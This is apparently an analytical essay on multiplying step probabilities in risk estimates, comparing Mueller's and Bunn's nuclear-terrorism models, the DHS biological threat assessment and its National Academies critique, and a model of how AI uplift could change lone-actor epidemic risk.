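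Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a star. Each factor could independently be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 with intelligent life, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy had no intelligent life 21.45% of the time.

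The average number of stars with intelligent life is 100 in both calculations. But with ranges, a few draws give enormous numbers and many give almost none, so an empty galaxy would not be surprising. The researchers also ran the real Drake equation with different combinations of published guesses. The average number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy was 53 million, the median was 100, and there was a 30% chance of fewer than one.

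A shared unknown also affects estimates of whether anyone will succeed with a weapon. In the seven-step example, if 20 actors try in a year (again an invented number), using the midpoint answer of 0.8% for each attempt gives a 15% chance of at least one success. Using the average of 6.7% as the known chance gives 75%. The correct figure is about 37%, which comes from calculating the yearly chance for each possible value of p and then averaging. It is lower than 75% because if the steps are hard, they are hard for all 20 actors, so the attempts tend to fail together.

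So the average is the right number for expected harm, but it can overstate the chance that anything happens at all. Analysts can avoid this problem by keeping the whole range until the end of the calculation, usually by drawing random values thousands of times, as Walsh did. They also need to draw related unknowns together, because drawing every step separately would turn the 6.7% back into 0.8%.

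### More than one way to succeed

Multiplying the steps of a single route understates a project's overall chance of success if other routes could also work. For example, if a project has four independent routes, each with a hypothetical 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

That calculation assumes that somebody tries all four routes and that they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose the routes are four ways of acquiring something, each with a 50% chance of success, and all share the same later steps, which together have a 10% chance of success. Each route still has a 5% chance on its own, but trying all four raises the total to only 9.4%. Even a hundred ways of acquiring it couldn't raise the total above 10%, so extra routes matter most when they avoid the steps most likely to fail.

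Multiplying the steps gives too low an answer when a step is defined too narrowly. If the step is "buying from one particular supplier" rather than "acquiring", the calculation leaves out everyone who would have gone elsewhere. Narrow steps are easier to estimate, though, so the analyst may do better to estimate several narrow routes and then combine them.

People who want an event to look likely can make the opposite mistake by listing many routes and adding up their chances. Twenty routes at 5% each add up to 100%, but the chance that at least one works is 64% if the routes are independent, and could be far lower if they share a bottleneck. The 5% may also be too high, because some people won't put a route below 5%, just as some won't put a step above 90%, for fear of being overconfident. If the true chance of each route is 1%, twenty independent routes give only 18%.

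People often make this version of the error without using numbers. Someone says that AI could cause a disaster in many ways, and the listener concludes that one of them will probably happen. That can be true, but a long list of ways isn't enough to show it, just as a long list of obstacles isn't enough to show that a disaster is nearly impossible.

### Splitting steps and judging chains

Suppose an analyst gives "making" a 50% chance, then splits it into three smaller steps. If each small step also gets 50%, the chance of making the weapon falls to 12.5%, even though neither the work nor anyone's ability to do it has changed. To keep the original 50%, each small step would need about 79%. Bruce similarly complained that Silver could just as easily have chosen four stages or seven.

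People who judge a whole chain at once usually make the opposite mistake. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles and found that they overestimated the chance of several things all happening. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes one of the choices. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, though that bet had a 48% chance of winning and the single draw had a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman think people start from the 90% and don't adjust it down far enough.

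Adding detail can make a chain of events seem even more likely. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) questioned 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the invasion gave people a reason to expect the suspension.

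A believable story about a terrorist attack could mislead readers in the same way. Readers might find the attack likelier with each added detail, such as a plausible villain, a helpful chatbot or a step that seems to follow from the last. Multiplying the odds of the steps is a good way to correct this error.

In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) had 29 students watch a computer draw marbles from five boxes and then estimate the chance of particular draws. Their estimates were on average only 3 or 4 percentage points too high for single draws, but 17 or 18 points too high for pairs. Memory aids that showed the single probabilities reduced that overestimate, but watching more draws didn't. Most of the students seemed to take a kind of average of the two probabilities, when they should have multiplied them.

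These findings are compatible with Yudkowsky's concern. The people in these experiments estimated the odds of the whole chain directly, while he worries about people who estimate the odds of each step and then multiply correctly. The same person could overestimate the odds of an attack after reading a vivid story and underestimate them after multiplying estimates for ten steps in a spreadsheet.

Rating more steps above 90% isn't a safe fix either. In one experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, events that people had defined as having a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. If steps rated at 90% actually succeed 76% of the time, the chance that seven of them all succeed drops from 48% to 15%. An analyst needs evidence that a step is easy before giving it a high probability.

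How an analyst divides up the possibilities also changes the probabilities people give. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* reports that people tend towards giving every listed possibility the same probability. In an earlier experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, people's estimates of the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the next week tended towards one in two when they were asked whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day, and towards one in seven when they were asked which day would be hottest. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication, found support for the effect but concluded that it depends more on context than the researchers had expected.

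Splitting a category into parts can raise or lower how likely people judge it to be. Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler proposed in 1994, predicts that naming the parts usually makes the category seem more likely. In one experiment, people gave death from natural causes a 58% chance, but their separate estimates for cancer, heart attacks and other natural causes added up to 73%. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that naming typical examples had no effect, while naming unusual ones lowered the judged probability.

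These experiments don't directly test chain models, because they split an event into alternatives rather than steps. But a list of ways for a project to fail is a list of alternatives. Naming many common causes of failure may make failure seem more likely, which could be how Kaufman ended up with 75% for "other reasons". A list of ways to succeed could have the opposite effect.

The pull towards equal shares could affect chain models even more. Suppose an expert knows very little about a seven-step project. If asked whether the whole project will succeed, the expert has two possible answers and is pulled towards 50%. If asked which step will stop the project, the expert has eight possible answers, counting "none of them", and is pulled towards a 12.5% chance of success. If asked separately whether each step will succeed, the expert is pulled towards 50% for each one, which pulls the product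 towards 0.8%. An analyst could ask the same expert in all three ways. If the answers are that far apart, the expert probably doesn't know enough for any of them to be useful.

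## What happened when analysts multiplied the steps of nuclear and biological terrorism?

The Harvard researcher Matthew Bunn and the political scientist John Mueller analysed much the same plot, in which a terrorist group acquires nuclear material, makes a crude bomb and delivers it. Bunn's *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) multiplied the odds of three broad steps, allowed for about six attempts a decade, and got a 29% chance of an attack within ten years. Mueller's *Atomic Obsession* (2010) divided the plot into twenty steps, gave terrorists a 50% chance at each, and got an overall chance of about one in a million.

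### Twenty barriers

Mueller complains that people who warn about nuclear terrorism argue that a determined group could get past each obstacle, but rarely ask how likely the group is to get past them all. He lists twenty "barriers" in the scenario he considers most plausible. A few are technical, but many more concern secrecy and loyalty, such as whether a member of the group talks or a neighbour gets suspicious.

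He then gives the group a 50% chance at every barrier, which he regards as absurdly generous. The chance of passing all twenty is 1 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in a million. At one chance in three per barrier, which he considers more realistic, the chance falls to 1 in 3²⁰, or about 1 in 3.5 billion. Even at the generous odds, a hundred attempts would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a success, and he can imagine only perhaps a dozen attempts. He also expects later attempts to get harder, because the authorities can fix the weakness that each failure reveals.

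Mueller describes the exercise as "tentative and exploratory, or perhaps simply as illustrative", and tells readers who distrust such numbers that they can skip it. He is less tentative in his conclusion, where he calls the likelihood that a terrorist group will get an atomic bomb "vanishingly small".

He tried to choose independent barriers but admits that some are linked. For example, a group might prefer loyal recruits to skilled ones, which would make it harder to catch but less likely to build a working bomb. He argues that the links hardly matter, because even if the true odds were a thousand times higher than one in 3.5 billion, they would still be one in 3.5 million.

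But the links between barriers could require an even larger correction than a thousandfold. By a rough count, at least ten of the twenty barriers are largely about keeping secrets or staying loyal, and a disciplined group should do well at all of them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a group passes either all ten of those barriers or none, with one chance in three of passing. The twenty barriers then behave like eleven, and the overall chance is one in 177,000, which is almost 20,000 times higher than one in 3.5 billion. Real groups can't be that consistent, so the right correction is probably smaller, though nobody has measured it.

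Mueller also points out that he could have split one of his barriers into three, which would have cut his estimate to a quarter of its value if terrorists had a 50% chance of overcoming each.

### Three steps and repeated attempts

Bunn starts with the number of attempts rather than the obstacles to success. He assumes that two terrorist groups in the world are capable enough to have some chance of succeeding, and that each has a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year. That gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year, or six a decade.

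Each attempt uses one of four routes to acquire a weapon or material: theft by outsiders, theft with inside help, purchase on a black market, or supply by a state. He assigns each route a share of the attempts and a chance of success. Outsider theft accounts for 20% of attempts and works 20% of the time, while inside theft accounts for 30% and works 30% of the time. The black market accounts for 30% and works 20% of the time, and supply by a state accounts for 20% and works 5% of the time. Multiplying each share by its chance of success gives the four numbers in brackets below, which add up to a 20% chance of acquiring material. He multiplies that by a 40% chance of making a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering it and setting it off:

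P = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.01) × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

The published calculation misprints the chance that a state supplies material as 0.5 instead of 0.05, but its answer is correct for 0.05. A 5.6% chance per attempt and 0.6 attempts a year give a yearly chance of 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%. Over ten years that becomes 29%, which matches the average answer in a 2005 poll of security experts. Bunn attributes the match to coincidence.

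He calls these inputs "one plausible estimate" and says that nobody can calculate the risk reliably. Informed observers had put the ten-year risk at anywhere from 1% to 50%. If he halves both the chance of acquiring material by each route and the chance of making a bomb, the ten-year risk falls to 8%. Readers can substitute their own numbers. He argues, though, that even a much smaller risk would justify a lot of prevention. He puts the damage from an attack at $4 trillion, so a 1% chance per decade would still mean an expected loss of $40 billion.

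Some of the inputs are based on a small number of past cases. Bunn counts between three and six known attempts by terrorists to acquire nuclear weapons or material over the previous fifteen years, which would mean a 10% to 20% chance that a given group makes an attempt in a given year. He uses 30% because some attempts may have gone undetected. If he had counted only the known cases and kept the other inputs the same, the ten-year risk would be 11% to 21%.

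The chances of success are much closer to guesses. As far as Bunn could tell, terrorists had not instigated any of the confirmed thefts, and none of the known black-market cases involved a real buyer. He found no evidence that a group had tried to get material from a state. A record of three to six attempts without a known success is weak evidence for lower numbers, because if each attempt had a 20% chance of acquiring material, there would still be a 51% chance that all three failed, or a 26% chance that all six did.

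### Where the gap comes from

| | Twenty-barrier estimate (2010) | Three-step estimate (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in one attempt | 20 | 3, with four routes through the first |
| Chance at each step | 50%, or one in three | 20% acquiring (average of the routes), 40% making, 70% delivering |
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1 in 1,048,576, or 1 in 3.5 billion | 5.6%, or about 1 in 18 |
| Number of attempts | One, then 100 and 1,000 as variations | 0.6 a year |
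| Headline result | About one in a million per attempt | 29% per decade |

Using Mueller's even odds, the headline results differ by a factor of about 300,000. A small part of that gap arises because Bunn's figure covers a decade of attempts and Mueller's covers only one. Six attempts raise Bunn's 5.6% to 29%, a factor of about five, and would raise Mueller's one in a million to about one in 175,000. For a single attempt, the two estimates still differ by a factor of about 59,000.

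Surprisingly, the typical chance of success across Bunn's three steps (the geometric mean) is only 38%, which is lower than 50%. Three steps at 50% would have given 12.5%, more than twice his answer. On a step-by-step comparison, the number of steps therefore explains all of the remaining gap.

However, each of his steps also covers much more work. To get 5.6% from twenty steps, each would need a chance of about 87%. Someone who compares the same stretch of work in both estimates will therefore attribute the whole gap to the probabilities. Both descriptions are correct, because the chance at each step depends on how many steps the plot is divided into. It is more useful to ask which part of the plot the two writers disagree about.

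| Part of the plot | Barriers | Chance at 50% per barrier | Chance in the three-step estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | 5 | 3.1% | 20% | 6 |
| Making, including moving the material and staying hidden | 10 | 0.1% | 40% | 410 |
| Delivering | 5 | 3.1% | 70% | 22 |
| Whole attempt | 20 | 0.0001% | 5.6% | 59,000 |

Mueller and Bunn give fairly close odds for acquiring the nuclear material but very different odds for making the bomb. Most of Mueller's ten barriers to making it are chances for someone to notice the plot, talk about it or lose heart, and only one or two are about engineering. Bunn thinks the work could be small and hard to detect, and he includes the risk of exposure in a single 40% chance of success. Much of the gap therefore depends on whether staying hidden for months counts as one hurdle or many.

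In a note on Bunn's paper, Mueller calls the probabilities "wildly favorable to the terrorists". He calculates that a 40% chance of making the bomb amounts to nearly 90% at each of eight barriers, and that a 70% chance of delivering it amounts to well over 90% at each of five. His arithmetic is right, but 90% seems too high mainly if the barriers are treated as independent. A group that has kept its secret past seven barriers might well have a 90% chance at the eighth. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, called Bunn's estimate "detailed, plausible" while noting that he didn't consider it definitive.

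No terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon in the twenty years since Bunn's paper, which should move people slightly towards Mueller's estimate. A yearly risk of 3.4% would give a 50% chance of twenty years without an attack, while a risk close to zero would give a nearly 100% chance. The record therefore favours the lower estimate by about two to one, which is very little when the two estimates differ by a factor of tens of thousands. It is strong evidence against higher estimates. Mueller mentions that in 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the yearly chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20%. At that rate, there was only about a 1.4% chance of no explosion in the next nineteen years.

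The chance of an attack also depends heavily on how many years are counted. An essay from NDU Press (2018) explains that a 10% yearly chance over fifty years makes an attack almost certain. At 3.4% a year, the chance over fifty years would be about 82%. Few people would expect the yearly chance to stay the same for that long, though, since terrorist groups come and go and governments change their defences.

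### Making the plot fail somewhere

Michael Levi's *On Nuclear Terrorism* uses the same structure to argue about defence. Terrorists must succeed at every stage, so the defence only has to stop them once. According to a review published by the Arms Control Association, Levi thinks several layers of defence can work well together even if each is fairly ineffective alone. His "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism" is that whatever can go wrong for the terrorists might go wrong.

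At a talk reported by the Wilson Center, Levi said that even a small rise in the chance of failure at each stage could substantially reduce the overall risk. Under the product rule, ten steps that each have an 80% chance of success give an 11% chance overall. Lowering each step's chance to 75% cuts the total almost in half, to 5.6%.

Mueller borrows the example of ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, from Levi, who thought a group facing such odds might decide a nuclear plot wasn't worth trying. If so, a better defence makes attempts rarer as well as less likely to succeed. Bunn makes the same point about his own model, in which a group's chance of trying depends on how it rates its prospects.

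Levi preferred to avoid numbers. Mueller quotes him as saying that a more quantitative approach to so complex a subject usually becomes "intractable or meaningless". Levi considered nuclear terrorism a "genuine possibility" and thought a good defence could only "tilt the odds in our favor". So two writers can accept the same account of how a plot fails and still disagree about how likely it is to succeed. Levi's advice is sound whether the starting chance is 10% or one in a million, though at one in a million it may not justify much spending.

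Bunn would put most of the effort into preventing terrorists from acquiring nuclear material, because the authorities know where it is while it sits in storage, but after a theft it could be anywhere. Levi's layers of defense still help if security at the storage site fails, but they have to cover a much larger area.

### A tree with seventeen stages

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a much larger calculation, the Biological Threat Risk Assessment, intended to guide government spending on biodefence. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, part of a 2008 review by the National Academies' National Research Council, explains how it worked.

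The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that branches at every stage of an attack, and covered 28 biological agents. Twelve of the tree's seventeen stages represented what the attackers might do, and the other five represented whether the authorities detected or stopped them. Each complete path through the tree was one scenario, and its probability was the product of the conditional probabilities along the path. To calculate the risk, the assessment multiplied each scenario's probability by its expected deaths and added up the results. The probabilities came from expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting estimates from specialists. The experts gave ranges, and a computer drew values from those ranges 500 times.

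The tree for a single agent could have up to 192,928 paths, and a typical path had a probability of around one in ten billion. That is smaller than Mueller's one in 3.5 billion, but the two figures aren't comparable, because many of the tree's branches are choices, and an unlikely choice isn't necessarily a difficult one. If an attacker picks at random from four options at each of ten stages, and every combination works, each path has a probability of 1 in 4¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, but the attack is certain to succeed. To find the total probability, analysts have to add up the probabilities of the paths.

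The council found several faults, and the most important concerned those choices. The department had asked experts how likely attackers were to choose each option, then treated the answers as fixed. Fixed probabilities work for floods and worn-out machine parts, but attackers look at the defences and choose their targets and methods accordingly. The National Academies give the example of a discovery that completely changes how harmful one agent is expected to be. In the department's model, the probability that terrorists would choose that agent would not have changed.

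The council wanted analysts to calculate the attackers' choices from what the attackers want, know and can afford. The National Academies wrote that the probability of a choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". They advised against using the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected it.

Another fault was in the treatment of repeated attacks. If attackers who have succeeded once get away with each further attack with probability λ, the expected number of attacks before the authorities stop them is

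1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

When λ is 90%, the correct answer is 10, but the formula in the department's report gives 1.25 and the department's attempted correction gives 91. The National Academies doubted that even the right formula would be very useful, because the government would change its defences after a first attack, and every probability in the tree would then need a new estimate.

The council also thought that asking experts for ranges was a waste of effort, because replacing each range with its average would leave the overall results unchanged. That is true only if the uncertainties at different steps are unrelated, but several steps may well depend on the same unknown, such as the attackers' skill.

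### The department's reply

The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008) rejects most of this. The department said the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists want and how they make decisions. A member of the council's own committee had argued at a 2007 meeting that this was possible. The department also reported that the outside risk experts it consulted disagreed about whether analysts should use fixed probabilities for terrorists' choices.

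The Department of Homeland Security also had a good objection to the council's alternative. The proposed models assumed that attackers would choose whatever caused the most harm, which requires attackers to know which option that is. The department pointed out that the US government couldn't always predict the consequences of an attack, even after a decade of sophisticated modelling. A realistic model would need to use the consequences that terrorists expect, and there was very little evidence about those.

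The department conceded only one mathematical error, the one about repeated attacks. It said the mistake hadn't changed any published result, because the assessment reported each agent's share of the total risk and the faulty multiplier cancelled out. It also said a simpler analysis, done at the same time with a different method, had agreed with 75% to 80% of the ranking. After the final review came out, the Department of Homeland Security's *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008) was milder and promised to adopt the recommendations that the department found credible and well supported.

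The department was probably right that a good analyst allows for an intelligent enemy. But the analyst's estimate is based on how the enemy would respond to today's defences. To compare ten ways of improving them, the government would need a new estimate from the analyst for each one, or a model of how attackers would react.

Fixed probabilities can make a defence look better than it is. Bunn assumes that 30% of attempts to acquire material use the black market, one of his four routes, and that 20% of those succeed. If the authorities closed that market completely and the attackers who would have used it simply failed, the average chance of acquiring material would fall from 20% to 14%. But a group that always chose the most promising route would already be relying on inside help, which has a 30% chance of success, so closing the market wouldn't affect it.

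Assuming that attackers always choose the best route can instead overstate the risk, since they may misjudge the routes or lack the contacts for the best one. The council accepted that its approach would err on the side of caution. The National Academies also suggested exercises in which people play attackers with limited resources and information. These would avoid assuming that terrorists know everything, although a few volunteers may not think much like terrorists.

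The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes the same problem. It notes that analysts can readily estimate future risks from past frequencies when they have plenty of reliable statistics, but that for nuclear war and nuclear terrorism there is little direct evidence, the circumstances are very uncertain, and opponents adapt.

In 2008 the council objected to treating an opponent's decisions like the failure rate of a pump, but the Academies kept multiplying probabilities. A follow-up, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis* (2024), describes computing a scenario's probability from a series of conditional probabilities, which account for the links between events. The inputs can come from experts, models and similar situations, and analysts should revise their beliefs as new information arrives, allowing for false alarms and missed warnings.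 Event trees can do all of this if analysts keep the probabilities up to date.

### What illustrative numbers are good for

Bunn's paper estimates the effects of two policies, and the results show that this kind of work is useful but easy to get wrong. In the first, better security halves the chance that either kind of theft succeeds, cuts the chance of a black-market purchase by 40% and discourages a fifth of attempts. Bunn correctly calculates that the ten-year risk falls from 29% to 14%. In the second, counterterrorism removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the remaining groups' chance of success by 40%. Bunn gives the resulting risk as 9.4%, but he multiplied 0.034 by 0.6 when he should have used 0.056, the chance per attempt. The correct figure is about 15%.

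In the published figures, counterterrorism looks clearly better than security at the source, but the two are about equal once the sum is corrected. Readers can find the mistake because Bunn printed every input, and the corrected comparison is informative even though nobody knows the inputs' true values. The comparison still depends on the model's structure, including the assumption that attackers keep using the four routes in the same proportions. Bunn warns that the choice of structure usually adds far more uncertainty than the values do.

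The Homeland Security assessment reported only each agent's share of the total, so the department could rank agents without defending any absolute figure. Its officials said the White House wanted a ranking. The National Academies objected that if better detection and response cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, no number in the published results would change. A ranking can therefore help a government divide up a biodefence budget but not decide how large it should be.

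Estimating the level of risk requires accurate inputs. With the same six attempts a decade, Mueller's even odds give one chance in 175,000 and Bunn's values give 29%. If a new tool, such as an AI system, doubled the chance of passing one step in each model, Mueller's figure would rise to one in 87,000, which would worry few governments, and Bunn's would rise to 51%.

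## How do current models turn AI test results into a yearly risk?

A trial or benchmark can show that AI makes people better at one step. To turn that into a yearly risk, somebody has to estimate what the test didn't measure, such as how many people would try, how many would get caught, and how many people an attack would kill. Righetti at GovAI, an AI governance non-profit, has done this for one biological scenario, and SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has done it for cyberattacks.

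In Righetti's scenario, one person or a group of up to five deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, with no state or terrorist organisation directing them. He chose such small actors partly because they are the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. The model excludes states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so his figures cover only part of the biological risk.

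### Six inputs

The model divides the world's potential attackers into people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM field, and everyone else. For each group, it multiplies the number of people who could afford the equipment by the shares who could do the laboratory work, who would avoid being caught or otherwise stopped, and who would start an attempt in a given year. It then multiplies the result by the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and by the number of deaths an epidemic would cause.

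The table shows his central values. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is for the AI scenario.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would avoid getting caught or stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would start an attempt, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
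| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The AI scenario starts from two hypothetical test results. In one, a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of graduates to complete a demanding laboratory project within three months. In the other, expert judges rate the attack plans that graduates write with AI as satisfactory. The scenario also assumes nobody adds new safeguards.

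Righetti adds the 10 percentage points directly to the graduates' laboratory success. He doubles the figure for PhDs, reasoning that an AI system this good would probably help experts a bit too. He also doubles the attempt rate for everyone without a PhD, because more people might try if they knew AI had improved their odds.

The share who avoid getting caught stays the same, even though the scenario includes AI that is good at planning. Before AI, the few graduates who could do the laboratory work were unusually able and determined, so they were probably also better than average at staying hidden. With AI, less exceptional people could do the work too, and he assumes that their weaker abilities roughly cancel out the help they get with planning.

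These changes produce the sevenfold rise described earlier, from 0.15% to 1.05% a year. The 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 12.75% with it. So the top of the range without AI is higher than the central estimate with it.

### Does the multiplication work?

The ranges come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation 100,000 times with random draws. Walsh used the same method. The simulation gives a median (the middle answer) and a 90% range, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of answers.

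Anyone can check the central estimates by hand. For PhDs without AI, 150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67 gives about 20,000 people who could carry out an attack. At 0.3 attempts per million people, there is a 0.6% chance each year that one of them tries, and a fifth of that is 0.12%. The same sum for every group gives:

| Group | Yearly chance without AI | Yearly chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.12% | 0.24% |
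| Graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total from rounded values | 0.16% | 1.14% |
| Simulated result | 0.15% | 1.05% |

The totals are close. Rounding explains some of the difference, and the median of a simulation doesn't have to equal the product of the central values.

One row must be corrected for the calculation to match the published result. The report's summary tables label the 67% and 26% as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but a more detailed table gives almost the same numbers as success rates. If they were failure rates, the AI scenario would come out at about 2.7%, not the published 1.05%. The report is also inconsistent about the value for people without PhDs, which is 26% in some tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. These values would give 1.1%, 1.4% and 2.0% respectively in the AI scenario.

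The death estimates differ more from the published figures. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice the published 2,000. In the AI scenario, the same calculation gives about 26,000, compared with the published 14,000. The gap seems to arise because 2.5 million is the average of a very lopsided range, from 100,000 to 10 million, with a median of only about 1 million, whereas the published death tolls are medians.

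This matters because expected deaths should be an average. If the simulated results follow a lognormal distribution, the lopsided curve he assumes for most inputs, their average is about four times their median. That would mean roughly 8,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 57,000 with it. The average yearly chances would also be higher than the medians, though by a smaller factor, at about 0.35% and 2.6%. AI would still increase expected deaths sevenfold, but the extra deaths would come to nearly 50,000 a year instead of the published 12,000.

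### How much of the increase is skill?

If AI improved people's laboratory skills but nobody became more willing to try, the total would rise from 0.16% to about 0.7%. Higher attempt rates account for the rest of the rise to 1.14%, which is a little under half of the whole increase. Higher attempt rates alone would raise the total only to about 0.2%, because most of the extra people who tried would fail.

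Righetti finds the same interaction when he varies the graduates' figures in his simulation. Raising only their laboratory success to 10% leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only their attempt rate to one per million leaves it below 33,000. Raising both takes the median above 100,000.

In his simulation, people with PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk without AI and about a fifth with it. AI increases the number of people capable of an attack elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he thinks are less likely to try.

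If the attempt rates apply to everyone in each group, including those who would fail, the model implies that there are already about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, a figure the report doesn't discuss. Only about one in 1,600 of these would cause an epidemic. The model is therefore consistent with sceptics' view that almost every attempt would fail, at least before AI.

The model's rate of 2.6 attempts a year adds up to about 80 in thirty years. One database that Righetti uses lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and few of them seem to have wanted an epidemic. He argues that public records miss most plots, and experts he interviewed thought the true number of people intending to use one particular toxin was more than thirty times the official count. That could be right, but it means the model depends on many unrecorded attempts.

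### Where the numbers come from

The number of people is the best-supported input. Righetti estimates it by scaling up American statistics on degrees and wealth to the rest of the world.

Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. An earlier panel of 12 experts gave novices a 0% to 5% chance of success and highly skilled people a 55% to 75% chance. A larger survey implied a chance of about 1% for graduates and 11% for PhDs. As a rough check, he uses error rates from other skilled work. If the project has 14 hard stages and people make mistakes at each about 3% of the time, as surgeons do, 65% of attempts would succeed. He points out that this treats the stages as independent, which makes the answer too low.

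The risk also depends on how long attackers persist. He estimates from past terrorist plots, surveys, and data on diets and gym memberships that 32% of people who put in a month of work would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Participants in the trial in his AI scenario are paid to keep going for three months. If only a third of real attackers would last that long, a gain of 10 percentage points in the trial could mean a gain of little more than 3 points among attackers. Using 3 points for graduates, with everything else unchanged, would lower the AI estimate from 1.14% to about 0.7%. The gain could be bigger if AI also made people less likely to give up.

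The evidence on the chance of getting caught comes from a mix of other activities. Of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War, only two (6%) at least injured the target. Of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 (78%) succeeded. Individuals who tried to get biological weapons succeeded 21% of the time. None of these activities is very similar to the one being modeled, and the model uses several of them only as upper or lower limits.

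He estimates the chance that a release becomes an epidemic by multiplying three judgements, which gives 16%, and rounding up to 20%. He relies heavily on private conversations with experts for this estimate. He estimates deaths per epidemic from the history of natural epidemics, which provides plenty of data, but a few enormous outbreaks account for much of the average.

The attempt rate has the weakest evidence and appears to contain a mistake. In the main text, Righetti compares would-be attackers with people who plot to kill presidents, and gives a rate of 32 plots per 400 million people per year, or about 0.1 per million. The appendix gives one plot per 400 million people per year, which is 32 times lower. The appendix's arithmetic is right, since 32 plots among about 175 million American adults over more than seventy years is roughly one per 400 million people per year.

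The appendix also estimates that, overall, about one person in a billion would seriously attempt such an attack in a given year. The main model uses a rate thirty times higher for graduates and ten times higher for everyone else. If the appendix's figure applies to everyone without a PhD and doubles with AI, as before, the yearly chance rises from about 0.12% to 0.28%. AI would still more than double the risk, but not multiply it by seven.

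### What other forecasters think

Six experts in relevant subjects and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting events) reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1% (range 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (range 0.1% to 3.3%) in the AI scenario. Median estimated deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

These are close to Righetti's own figures, but the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning and saw in the survey what the model implied before they gave their final answers. He accepts that this may have anchored them. The instructions also warned them about the multiple-stage fallacy and asked them to raise their estimates for later steps accordingly. This is good advice but hard to follow. One reviewer didn't know how to make the chance of avoiding capture conditional on laboratory success because the two were "too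 intertwined".

The medians are close, but individual reviewers also disagreed a lot. On some inputs, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's. The experts estimated a smaller effect from AI than Righetti did. Their median for the number of people capable of an attack rose from 75,000 to 350,000, while his rose from 89,000 to 981,000. One reviewer didn't believe that AI would solve the technical problems for a lone attacker.

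A separate 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute is better evidence on the anchoring question, because its 46 experts and 22 superforecasters answered without seeing Righetti's estimates. Righetti reports that their median estimate of the yearly chance was about 0.3%, rising to about 2% under the AI capabilities closest to his scenario. Their baseline may be higher than his because the question included accidents as well as deliberate attacks. He says he didn't know their baseline when he made his own estimate, but he used the survey's answers for several inputs, so the two results aren't fully independent.

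The median survey respondent gave a graduate a 0.8% chance of succeeding at the laboratory work after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Few people would persist for a year, but those who did would account for 63% of the successes. AI would therefore add most to the risk if it helped people who now give up after a few months.

Some of the answers were hard to believe. Two people's estimates implied that one person in a thousand would make a serious attempt each year, which would mean 150 attempts a year among 150,000 biology PhDs.

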